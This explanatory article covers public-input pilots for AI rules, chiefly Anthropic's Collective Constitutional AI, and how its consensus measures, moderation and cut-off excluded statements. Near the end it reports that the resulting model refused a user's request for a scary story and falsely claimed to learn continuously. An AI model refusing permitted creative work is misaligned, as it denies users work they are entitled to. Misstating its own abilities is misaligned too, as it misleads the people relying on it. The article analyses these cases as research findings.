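# How public-input pilots for AI rules handled statements that failed to reach consensus

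## The pilots and how they measured agreement

Public-input pilots for AI rules are experiments in which a company or research group asks members of the public how AI systems should behave, then tries to turn the answers into something a developer can use. Most concern chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make them normally decide on their own what a chatbot refuses to do, how it talks about politics and when it may give medical advice. Between 2022 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) each tried some form of public input on questions like these.

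The organisers had to decide what to do with rules that only some participants wanted. How they measured agreement settled much of that decision. A rule with 80% support can count as a consensus or as a failure to reach it, depending on who the other 20% are and whether the organisers count them separately.

### The four efforts

Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran its pilot in 2023 with CIP, a research organisation in San Francisco. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults in the United States took part. The organisers matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. The goal was to produce a constitution, a list of principles that a developer uses to train a language model. The finished text, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional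 AI public input process* (Anthropic, 2023), has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the list that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude. Axios covered the results on 23 October 2023 in *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid outside teams to run experiments. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten grants of $100,000. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI wrote that advances in the process mattered more than the specific answers, and that it did not, for the time being, intend the experiments to bind its decisions.

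Meta calls its events Community Forums. Two of them, in 2022, covered the related subjects of climate misinformation (257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States) and bullying in the metaverse. According to Meta's list, the forums on AI followed in October 2023 (1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States), October 2024 (887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) and November 2025 (503 people in India and the United States). Meta designs and runs the forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums produce survey results from before and after a discussion rather than a list of rules, and Meta's product and policy teams take those results into account.

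CIP began its alignment assemblies in 2023. It uses the name for any public process meant to steer AI development, and it said that year that it was still experimenting with methods, so assemblies have no standard size or output. The assemblies overlap with the other efforts. OpenAI named CIP as a partner when it launched its grants, and CIP presented the Anthropic pilot, which involved roughly 1,000 Americans and produced a constitution, as one way of running an assembly.

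### How Polis sorts voters into groups

The Anthropic pilot ran on Polis, an open-source platform started in 2012 that became known through its use in Taiwan. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to statements, but if a view is missing they can write a new statement for other participants to vote on. The organisers also write some seed statements to start the process (21 in Anthropic's case). Huang and colleagues changed the software so that people had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

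Polis uses the votes to compute opinion groups, which are clusters of people who voted alike. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the steps in *Polis*. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty because nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants with fewer than seven votes. It then places the rest on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a standard technique for finding the few directions along which people differ most. People with few votes would bunch up in the middle of this map, so the software moves them outward by a correction factor. Finally, a clustering algorithm tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number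 that gives the cleanest separation.

In a 2015 conversation about whether Uber should operate in Taiwan, this procedure sorted 1,238 people into two groups, one favourable to Uber and one opposed. It used only their votes, without asking which side they were on, and it formed the two groups in the Anthropic pilot the same way. Members of an opinion group need not share an age, a party or a region.

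Polis always divides participants into between two and five groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and lists this restriction among the developer's choices that shape every result. Even a conversation in which nearly everyone agrees will produce at least two groups, so the two groups in the Anthropic pilot are not by themselves evidence of a split. Anthropic's blog post on the pilot, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports both a high degree of consensus on most statements and two separate opinion groups.

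Gelauff found a second weakness, which is that the final grouping depends partly on how the conversation unfolded. Polis recalculates while people are still voting, and each round starts from the previous result. An outsider who downloads the votes therefore cannot reproduce the exported groups. He advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. This advice has some merit for any score that Polis computes group by group, because a different grouping of the same people gives a different score.

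The votes are also sparse. Anthropic's participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report 34 each, but dividing the total by the number of participants gives 38. Moderation left 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on about one in eight. Each statement received at most about 139 votes on average, split between two groups.

### Four ways a statement can fall short

Statements drop out of these processes at different points and for different reasons. Some never get a full vote because the organisers remove them in moderation. On Polis, organisers can approve each new statement before anyone sees it, or let statements through and remove some later. In the Uber conversation, participants submitted nearly 200 statements, and 98 remained after the facilitators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. In the Anthropic pilot, the number fell from 1,127 to 275.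 The voting record doesn't show how much support the removed statements would have won.

A statement is divided when one group supports it and another opposes it. Anthropic, for example, left out the proposal that AI "should prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare" because it lacked consensus across the two opinion groups. Often the wording divides people more than the subject does. Small and colleagues note that opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could be better. An organiser who records taxi service as a topic on which the public disagrees would miss this point of agreement.

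Rejected statements are those that most participants in every group oppose. In one sense they are the easiest to deal with, since the public has given a clear answer. Shared opposition is also a kind of consensus, and a rejected statement reworded as a prohibition might pass any test for consensus.

Unsettled statements are those on which many people pass. The third button in the Anthropic pilot read "Pass / Unsure", and people may have clicked it because they did not understand the statement, had no opinion, thought the answer depended on the case, or wanted to get to the next card. These reasons call for different responses (clearer wording, more background material, a narrower rule), but the vote does not record which one applied. Huang and colleagues say they did not analyse which statements drew the most passes, though they published the data for others to do so.

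In its account, Anthropic labeled the statements it left out after the vote as having low overall agreement or lacking consensus across opinion groups. The second label corresponds to divided statements, but the first covers both rejected and unsettled ones. For example, "AI should be an ordained minister" looks like a rejection, but "AI should not give advice" could have failed because people opposed it or because they could not tell what kind of advice it meant.

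### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is a simple majority, the share of voters who agree, with a threshold of 50%. The result depends on whether the share is based on everyone who voted or only on those who agreed or disagreed. If 40% agree, 10% disagree and 50% choose "pass", support is 40% by the first method and 80% by the second.

Majority voting also lets a large group outvote a small one every time. Bridging measures are meant to prevent this by looking at support within each group. In its strictest form, bridging support is the lowest level of agreement found in any group, so a proposal ranks high only if every group backs it. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this rule for one of the OpenAI grants, with groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. One of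 their results screens, from a session with 273 people on vaccine information, shows two answers that each had 55% agreement overall. Agreement with the first, which said to provide all available information and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control, fell to 46% among people under 34. Agreement with the second, which said to state that there is a debate and then give the exact arguments, was at least 51% in all the segments for age, religion and gender. The two answers tie on a majority count, but the second ranks higher on bridging support.

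Taking the lowest figure is less reliable when there are many groups, because it is more likely that one of them is small and scores low by chance. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The organisers used the same rule with a fixed threshold, but saw a risk in it where there were many demographic segments. So they added a second list of statements, chosen with the algorithm behind Community Notes (the social network X's system for ranking corrections written by users), and accepted any statement that appeared on either list.

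The choice of groups matters at least as much as the formula. Demographic groups are easy to explain and an organiser can fix them in advance, but an opinion minority may be spread evenly across all of them. If 15% of people in every age band, party and faith strongly oppose a rule, the lowest support in any group can still be 85%. This seems to have happened in Konya and colleagues' sessions. Every guideline they produced had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, yet OpenAI reports that each session contained a small group who felt strongly that restricting what an assistant may answer was always wrong, and whose view did not prevail. Opinion groups built from votes are more likely to pick up such people, but no participant chose to belong to those groups.

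Polis's measure is group-aware consensus, or GAC. For each opinion group the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

GAC = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B) × … and so on for every group

The score lies between 0 and 1. Because it is a product, low agreement in one group pulls it down, and high agreement in the other groups can only partly offset this. The score does not weight groups by size, so a group of fifty people counts as much as a group of nine hundred.

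The shares are not raw percentages. Small and colleagues estimate each one as

(1 + number of agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + number of all votes in the group)

where "all votes" includes passes but leaves out people who never voted on the statement. With no votes at all the estimate is one half, and each new vote moves it away from there. If four people in a group have voted and all four agreed, the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83, and not 1. This keeps a statement with a handful of lucky votes from going straight to the top. It also means that a pass lowers GAC exactly as much as a disagreement does, since either one adds to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top.

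The meaning of a score depends on the number of groups. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, the score is 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. A threshold from one conversation therefore cannot be applied directly to another in which Polis has found a different number of groups.

The papers use several names for the same idea. Konya and colleagues call the Polis score "group informed consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses that term too, for opinions with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. It gives "bridging-based ranking" as the common name for selecting posts that diverse groups approve of.

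The last measure looks for disagreement directly. Huang and colleagues devised a polarization index (PI) for the Anthropic pilot:

PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

PI is 1 when agree and disagree votes are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The researchers also calculated an adjusted version by multiplying PI by the share of votes that were not passes, reasoning that a pass signals neutrality or indecision and so dilutes the conflict. The median across the pilot's statements was 0.25, or 0.23 after adjustment, which they took as a sign that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. PI is calculated from all participants' votes together, without dividing them into opinion groups.

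### The measures on four invented statements

The table below applies these measures to invented votes from two opinion groups. In S1, S2 and S3, everyone either agrees or disagrees. In S4, 50% of each group passes and 10% disagrees. The GAC column shows the product of the plain percentages, without the correction for small numbers.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Pass | Overall, groups of equal size | Overall, A is four fifths of the sample | GAC | PI (adjusted PI), groups of equal size |
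|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 88% | 84% | 0% | 86% | 87.2% | 0.74 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| S2 | 92% | 30% | 0% | 61% | 79.6% | 0.28 | 0.78 (0.78) |
| S3 | 12% | 10% | 0% | 11% | 11.6% | 0.01 | 0.22 (0.22) |
| S4 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.70 (0.35) |

S1 scores well on every measure, but only by a small margin. If only fifty people in each group had voted, with the same split of opinion, the correction for small numbers would lower its GAC to 0.716, below the 0.723 cut-off used in Anthropic's pilot.

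S2 is the statement on which the measures differ. A majority supports it when the groups are equal in size. When group A makes up four fifths of the sample, support is nearly 80%, which most pollsters would report as broad agreement. Its GAC is 0.28 in both cases because 70% of group B opposes it, and adding people to group A doesn't change that. Whether this is a merit depends on what one thinks group B is owed. If group B consists of the people the rule would burden, the low score seems to protect them. If Polis formed group B because it had to find at least two groups, a fairly arbitrary fifth of the sample has blocked something most people want.

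PI is also distorted when one group is a large majority. With equal groups, S2 is the most polarized of the four statements, at 0.78. If group A grows to four fifths of participants, its PI drops to 0.41, although nobody in either group has changed their mind. S4, at 0.70, would then look more contentious than S2. Adjusting for passes helps by lowering S4 to 0.35, but the two scores are then so close that an organiser using the index alone could hardly tell which statement had divided participants and which had confused them. A low PI is also ambiguous, because it can reflect shared opposition as well as shared support. S3 has the lowest PI in the table because nearly everyone is against it.

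GAC gives S2, S3 and S4 scores of 0.28, 0.01 and 0.16. All three fail, but the scores don't show that they fail for unrelated reasons. A score as low as S3's can result from rejection, but a statement on which 90% of each group passed and the rest agreed would also get 0.01. Similarly, a score close to S2's 0.28 can occur without any disagreement between the groups. If each group split evenly for and against a statement, its GAC would be 0.25. Bridging support doesn't distinguish the reasons for failure either, and it ranks the statements differently, with S4 (40%) ahead of S2 (30%).

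One could change the formula. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compares the Polis product for two groups with a variant that adds a second term, the share not agreeing in group A times the share not agreeing in group B. The variant is high whenever both groups tend to answer alike, in favour or against. If a pass counts as not agreeing, the statements in the table score 0.76 for S1, 0.33 for S2, 0.80 for S3 and 0.52 for S4. The rejected statement now scores well above the divided one. S3 also scores above S1, so the variant would be a poor way to choose rules for a constitution, but it would be useful as a second column beside GAC.

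For each statement and group, Polis already calculates how much more likely members are than non-members to agree, and how much more likely they are to disagree. It uses these ratios to describe the groups to participants. For S2, the ratio of agreement in A to agreement in B is about 3 (92 over 30). For S3 it is 1.2, and for S4 exactly 1. A low GAC with a ratio far from 1 suggests a divided statement. When the ratio is near 1, the share of passes distinguishes an unsettled statement from a rejected one, but the organiser still has to check whether the groups are split internally. An organiser can do this from the standard export in an afternoon, and participants learn considerably more from the result than from a list of statements that scored too low.

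The check is least reliable for the statements where it matters most, because Polis shows some statements more often than others. It gives each statement a weight that rises with the share of people who have agreed with it so far and falls with the share who have passed, then squares that weight. With everything else in the formula equal, and groups of equal size, S1 would come up about 18 times as often as S4 and about 60 times as often as S3. New statements get a temporary boost and statements that help to place people on the map get a lasting one, so S2 would keep collecting votes. Because S4 would not, if its first few readers passed over clumsy wording, the organisers may have too few votes to tell that from real indecision.

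## How Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI left statements out

The Anthropic team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), wrote a constitution from the highest-ranked ones and left out the rest. They did not write a minority version or attach a note on how participants had split.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators removed 852, leaving 275. The constitution has 75 principles, but that isn't the number of statements that passed, because the team merged similar statements after the vote. Huang and colleagues list the mergers in an appendix. About 72 statements went into 34 of the principles. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 113 statements passed and about 162 failed.

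### What the moderators removed and reworded

Anthropic and CIP agreed on moderation criteria in advance, drawing on existing guidelines for Polis conversations, and CIP then applied them on its own. According to Huang and colleagues' blog post, CIP could remove a statement if it was hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, poorly formatted or technically infeasible, or if it concerned what the product could do rather than the values it should follow.

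The moderators reworded statements where they could to keep them in. They changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which means nearly the same thing. Removing most of the duplicate and nonsensical statements presumably lost nothing of value either.

The removals for irrelevance are harder to defend. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model, a chatbot that could only write replies, could not report anything. But whether an AI should report its users' crimes is also a question about values, and people would probably have disagreed about it. The moderators also removed "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". A company can't carry that out by editing a constitution, but it is a position on who should have access to AI. In both cases the moderators judged that the idea didn't belong in the constitution,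 so nobody found out how much support it had.

Huang and colleagues also applied the rule unevenly. They kept "AI should be an ordained minister," although an AI can't be ordained through training principles. They also kept a statement about which principles developers should use in training, which is not about the chatbot's conduct. They concede that they made subjective calls and that reasonable people can disagree with them.

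The team didn't report how many statements it removed for each reason, so an outsider can't tell from its account whether the 852 removed statements were nearly all duplicates or included many awkward opinions. The team did publish its data from before and after processing, so someone could sort the removed statements by reason, but it would have been easier for the moderators to record a reason for each removal as they went.

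### Where the threshold came from

The team set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, not according to how much agreement a rule should have. By the team's count, Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. Two people independently broke the public statements down into separate ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team then added statements from the highest GAC down until they had 95 ideas. The last statement included had a GAC of about 0.723.

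Huang and colleagues give a technical reason for this. They were using Anthropic's training method unmodified and thought it was more likely to work on a constitution of familiar length and density. They also wanted to compare the two resulting models, and they saw no "true" reference point for a threshold. This approach is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that if Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution for Claude, more of the public's statements would have counted as consensus.

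With two opinion groups, a statement reaches the GAC threshold of 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees with it. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 77% in the other also passes, with a GAC of 0.73, while one with 84% in both fails, with 0.71. No statement could pass with less than 72.3% agreement in either group.

A statement needed much more than majority support to be included. If 60% of each group agreed, the GAC would be 0.36, half of what the statement needed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is true in that people who voted against a successful principle would still be subject to it.

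GAC scores for the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70 and a mean of 0.64, so more than half fell below the 0.723 cut-off. If about 113 statements passed, about two dozen must have scored between the median and the cut-off. Each of those had roughly 70% agreement or more in both groups, which most people would call broad support, but the team left them out along with the statements that had little support.

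### How much of the cut-off was chance

Participants voted on only a fraction of the statements, so every GAC is an estimate with some error. Huang and colleagues do not report margins of error or the size of each opinion group, but a rough calculation of the error is still possible.

With groups of equal size, the average of about 139 votes per statement comes to about 70 per group. For a statement at the cut-off, with 85% agreement in each group:

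Standard error of each group's share = √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.043

Standard error of GAC ≈ 0.85 × √2 × 0.043 ≈ 0.05

The 95% interval around 0.723 then runs from about 0.62 to 0.82. If one group was four times the size of the other, the smaller one supplied about 28 votes per statement, and the interval widens to roughly 0.60 to 0.85. The median statement, at 0.70, is well within both intervals. A statement with a true GAC of 0.70 had about a one-in-three chance of scoring above the cut-off, and one with a true GAC of 0.75 had about a three-in-ten chance of scoring below it.

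Small and colleagues explain that Polis shows some statements more often than others, so the real errors were probably larger for many statements. Some votes may also have gone to statements that moderators later removed.

Statements that few people saw also needed more agreement to reach the cut-off, because the correction for small numbers lowers a high score more when there are few votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* also describes this correction. A statement needed 86% actual agreement with 70 votes in each group, and over 88% with 20 votes in each.

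A statement that most of one group opposed would have missed the cut-off in any repeat of the exercise. The error matters for the many statements in the middle, where the team used a difference of two or three hundredths to decide whether a statement became a public principle or was left out. A second round of voting on the statements nearest the cut-off would have settled many of these cases, and participants had already shown that they could vote on thirty or forty statements in one sitting.

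### The exclusions that Anthropic published

Huang and colleagues published six examples of statements that were left out. Four had too little support overall. These were the statements that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), that AI should give no advice, that AI should be an ordained minister, and that AI should have emotions.

"Collective Constitutional AI" lists two statements that were left out for lack of consensus across the opinion groups. Under one, the AI would put the collective or common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Under the other, it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

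Huang and colleagues call these two "conflicting public statements", but the organisers wrote both. They appear word for word as numbers 19 and 20 on the list of 21 seed statements. So the only divided statements that Anthropic chose to publish show how participants reacted to a disagreement the organisers had set up, rather than the disagreements participants raised themselves. Those are in the public data, but readers have to know to look for them.

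Policymakers got a less detailed account. In a two-page policy memo of December 2023, Huang and colleagues wrote that the submissions "were then consolidated into a publicly-designed AI constitution", without mentioning that any statement had failed. Someone who read only the memo would think that the constitution contained what people had asked for, in edited form.

### What happened to the controversial seeds

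The seed statements offer a better view of what the filter removed, because the organisers published all 21 along with labels they had given them beforehand. They marked eight as potentially controversial. None of the eight appears in the Anthropic list of 75 principles, and none appears among the mergers. Since the team selected only by GAC at this stage, all eight must have scored below the cut-off. (One row of the merger list prints the wrong raw statements, so there is a small chance that a seed went into the principle on accepting different types of people.)

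The table pairs each controversial seed statement with the closest principle in the constitution. Which principle is closest is a matter of judgement.

| Seed statement, shortened | Closest principle in the constitution | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | Expand least on conspiracy theories or violence | Little |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | Accept people of different races, ages and religions | Any mention of non-Western views |
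| Prioritize the needs of marginalized communities | Be accessible to people with disabilities | The priority, and every other community |
| Address historical injustices and systemic biases | Act in line with universal human equality | Redress for the past |
| Protect free speech, even for harmful content | Be open and answer "without filter" | Speech as something to protect |
| Put the common good above individual rights | Encourage the common good between humans | The ranking |
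| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | Respect human autonomy | The ranking |
| Support democracy | None | All of it |

Nine of the other thirteen seeds are in the constitution, either alone or as part of a merged principle. These include being helpful, not being threatening, and not endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. The vote removed every statement that the organisers had predicted would cause trouble.

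The four uncontroversial seeds that failed were that the AI should be careful to balance both sides on political issues, should not act as if it gives official professional advice, should not act as if it has a human identity, and should obey the user. The seed on political balance failed even though a participant's statement asking for "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum" was included. People may have seen a difference between balancing political sides and providing balanced information. It is at least as likely that two similar statements scored close to the cutoff and fell on opposite sides of it.

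Participants rejected the sweeping statement "AI should not give advice", which is one of the published exclusions. The narrower seed statement, which was only about posing as a professional, also failed to reach consensus. Anthropic's own constitution has three principles on medical, legal and financial advice. The public constitution has none, so a developer who adopted it as written would lose all three, even though nobody had voted for the AI to act as a doctor.

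Statements on both sides of the dispute over diversity also failed. Participants gave low support to a statement against training AI on DEI principles, and the seed statements on marginalized communities and historical injustice fell short as well. When both sides fail, a consensus filter leaves the constitution silent on the dispute. That silence could mean that people want something in between, that they disagree sharply, or that they don't think the AI should have a view. A developer would need to respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the constitution which one applies.

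Huang and colleagues argue that the seed statements probably made no material difference to the result, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. That conclusion seems hasty. Nine of the 75 principles come wholly or partly from seeds. The organisers based seven of the seeds on Anthropic's existing constitution, and five of those were included in the public one. Some of the roughly 50% overlap they found between the two constitutions therefore came from these seeds.

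In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), other researchers use the constitution to test models trained on ratings from a panel chosen to resemble the US population. A language model wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles, 3,000 in all, and then ranked the answers. The researchers reasonably chose the constitution because it came from a representative public and not from their own pool of raters. But all the questions come from principles that passed the cut-off, so the test isn't designed to measure how a model handles free speech, historical injustice or support for democracy.

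### What merging and rewording changed

After the vote, three people independently grouped and combined similar surviving statements, again settling differences by discussion. The team then rewrote each result as a principle for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. In this method, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a given principle, so each principle has to be worded as a comparison, usually beginning "Choose the response that".

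The rule on racism and sexism went through both steps. It began as three statements:

- "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" (a seed)
- "AI should not encourage racism"
- "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference"

The team combined these statements into a rule that the AI "should not say or encourage racist or sexist things"; the second half of the rule covered discrimination. In the final version, the grader has to choose the response that "least encourages racism or sexism", says the fewest racist or sexist things and discriminates least.

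The team combined one statement about encouraging racism with another about saying sexist things. Very little of importance was lost, but no one voted on the final principle, and no participant had submitted or approved the idea that the AI should not encourage sexism. The combined principle also has no group-aware consensus (GAC) score of its own. The new wording turns a flat prohibition into a ranking, so if both responses are racist, the grader still picks one of them as the better answer.

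Other rewordings changed the statements more. The sexual harassment rule, which the moderators had already turned into a full sentence, became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This shifted the standard from what the AI does to how users see it, which depends on how easily they take offence. Participants had no chance to choose between the two standards.

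The merging removed politics as a subject. One participant asked for objective information covering "all sides to a question or political disagreement", and another asked for both sides of the political spectrum. The team combined these with a third statement to make a principle on "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". The word "political" does not appear in any of the 75 principles. These two participants had political disputes in mind, but the final text applies equally to factual disputes, such as whether the moon landing happened.

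Merging also affected how much each idea counted. The team combined duplicates so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people submitted it. They noted that Polis shows people different statements, so a participant might repeat an idea without knowing it was already there. But if many people independently ask for honesty, that may show they care about it. In the blog post, the team acknowledged that keeping duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and said they were not sure they had made the right trade-off.

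Ten statements on objectivity became four principles, and thirteen on reliability and honesty became eight. But single statements that the AI should be "more convenient", be least "scary" and have the least "jealousy towards humans" each became a full principle. The team gave all 75 principles the same weight, though it noted that some are probably more important to people than others.

### The alternatives the team considered

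Huang and colleagues mention other ways they could have built the constitution. They could have chosen a different threshold, or matched the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution (58) instead of the number of ideas (95). They could also have avoided rewording by using a fixed template, in which the grader picks the response most consistent with a public statement quoted exactly as people had voted on it. They decided against the template because it departed from a style they knew worked in training. For readers worried about the changes described above, the template is the most attractive option because it removes one of the two rewriting steps with almost no extra work.

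The most radical alternative was to keep every statement and weight it by its GAC, so that during training the grader would use high-scoring statements often and low-scoring ones rarely. A statement at 0.70 would count nearly as much as one at 0.723, so a small difference in score would no longer decide whether a statement was included. Minority views would have some influence, and nobody would have to justify a particular cut-off.

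This would probably have produced a very different model. The 275 statements have an average GAC of 0.64, for a total weight of 176. The roughly 113 statements that passed each scored between 0.723 and 0.96, so they account for between 82 and 108 of that total. The statements the team left out would therefore have supplied between two fifths and just over half of the training comparisons.

Many of those would have been mild statements that narrowly missed the cut-off, but weighting by GAC alone would have caused problems with the others. Because GAC is never negative, a statement that nearly everyone opposes still gets a small positive weight. The AI would therefore have been trained slightly towards being an ordained minister, for example. The two seed statements on liberty and the common good would both have been included, despite conflicting, with no guidance on when to follow which. The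 team could have reduced these problems by squaring the weights, or by leaving out statements that most people in both groups opposed, but either fix would again have required deciding where to draw a line.

The team also considered the platforms All Our Ideas and Remesh, and built a prototype on All Our Ideas before abandoning it at the last minute. Looking back, they thought they could have let participants discuss the statements with one another, shown them examples of how a model behaves, or asked them to judge particular cases. Discussion and examples might have helped with statements that failed because people were unsure what they meant, but it's less clear that they would have helped with statements people disagreed about.

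### How the trained model handled contested topics

Anthropic trained two small models the same way on the same data, changing only the constitution. One used the 75 public principles and the other used Anthropic's 58. The team also ran Claude Instant 1.2, a released model of the same size, for reference.

The public model and the standard model were practically identical in general ability. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. It showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Disability was among the categories that improved most, which the team connected with the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. The public model was less biased even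 though the filter had removed the seed statements on marginalized communities and historical injustice.

Human raters compared each pair of models 500 times and noticed little difference. The team's blog post reported no significant differences, but the paper reports a barely significant gap of 22 points on a rating scale for harm. A gap of that size means raters preferred one model about 53% of the time. It's hard to tell which model did better, because the paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

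The result most relevant to disagreement comes from OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those that different groups of Americans gave in Pew Research Center surveys. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The order of the groups, ranked by how well the answers represented them, did not change measurably. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

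Huang and colleagues think the public model scored lower because it more often declined to answer, usually saying that it preferred not to give subjective opinions. Survey respondents rarely do that, so refusals make a model's responses less similar to those of any group of people. They attribute the refusals to the public principles on impartiality.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team did not report how often each model refused, or retrain the public model without the impartiality principles to see whether the refusals went away. Anthropic's constitution also contains a principle against implying that the AI has opinions or religious beliefs, yet the model trained on it refused less. Claude Instant 1.2 also generally scored lower than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, so low scores were not unique to the public model, though the comparison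 is loose because Claude Instant had extra product features.

Participants voted for an AI that is unbiased and sticks to facts over opinion, so many of them would probably be satisfied if the model declined to say what it thought about abortion or gun control. OpinionQA measures whether a model answers as people do, which is different from what these participants asked for. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to represent the public.

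The public model seemed more forthcoming on disputes with a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, it said no and explained why, while the other model declined to take a view. Asked about climate change, both models first declined to judge, but the public model then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus. The team found these examples by reading the two constitutions and writing prompts that seemed likely to bring out differences, so the examples illustrate possible differences but can't establish how common they are.

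A few of the examples show consensus principles working badly. In one, the public model refused a user's request for a very scary story about death, which the team traced to the principle on choosing the least scary response. A large majority of both groups agreed that an AI should not be scary, presumably without horror fiction in mind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it. A vote on short statements can't reveal that kind of disagreement, so the principle still counts as consensus.

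In another example, someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, and it replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The other model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training. The team took the public model's answer as a sign that it was following its principle on learning from mistakes. But a constitution could not give the model that ability, and the moderators had removed a statement about keeping up with current events for the same reason. The public model's answer described an ability it lacked, even though its constitution had eight principles on reliability and honesty.

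These are all indirect checks on whether the model followed its constitution, and the team had no direct one. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles.

### What the team left unexamined

The team included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. This gap matters because several of the failed statements proposed ways to make those trade-offs. The seed statements on liberty, the common good and free speech each ranked one value above another. The vote excluded these rankings, so the constitution includes both respect for autonomy and encouragement of the common good without indicating which comes first.

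Training still has to produce some balance between liberty and the common good. The grader compares responses against individual principles, all weighted equally, so the balance probably depends in part on how many principles favor each side. Those numbers resulted from three people merging statements by hand. They did not intend to decide between liberty and the common good, but their decisions about what counted as a duplicate may have had some effect on the balance.

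The team also did not analyse the votes by demographic group. They cited privacy, and they did not want to claim that their participants spoke for any particular community. The survey company's tools did not allow them to include race in the sampling. The statement on prioritizing marginalized communities failed to reach consensus, and nobody checked whether members of those communities had voted for it. Huang and colleagues say that a demographic breakdown could help ensure that marginalized voices are adequately represented, and they suggest it as future work, along with an analysis of the passes.

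Very little is known about what participants thought of the outcome. The web page had a contact form for questions and feedback, and the team reports that nobody used it to describe a negative experience. This is weak evidence of satisfaction, because participants voted before the constitution existed and could not have used the form at that point to object to its contents. Those whose statements the moderators had removed may not have known about the removal. Neither the paper nor the blog post describes a follow-up survey that showed participants the 75 principles and asked whether they accepted them. CIP called the project a success in its announcement but reported no reactions from participants.

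Huang and colleagues argue that low polarization makes a subgroup less likely to feel poorly represented and reject the principles. They could have tested this cheaply by sending the same 1,002 people the finished constitution and a list of the statements left out, then asking members of each opinion group whether they could accept the constitution.

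## Rewriting proposals until opposed groups support them

Collective Dialogues, one of the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023, designed its process to find wording that opposed groups could accept. It drafted rules from answers that every demographic group tended to like, showed the draft to more members of the public, and revised it in response to their objections before a final vote. Anthropic's participants voted on statements as written, and when a statement failed, nobody asked what wording the other group could have accepted.

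OpenAI names two other teams, Energize AI and Recursive Public, that also designed their processes to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups. Both teams did much less rewriting. Energize AI's platform, Aligned, mainly filtered proposals, and Recursive Public either reported the splits it found or opened a second discussion about them.

### How Collective Dialogues turned answers into rules

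Konya and colleagues ran their sessions on Remesh, a platform where a moderator sends messages, polls and open questions to a group. Participants answer in their own words and then vote on each other's answers. In the first dialogue on each topic, 250 or 300 people read about the issue, discussed it and proposed rules.

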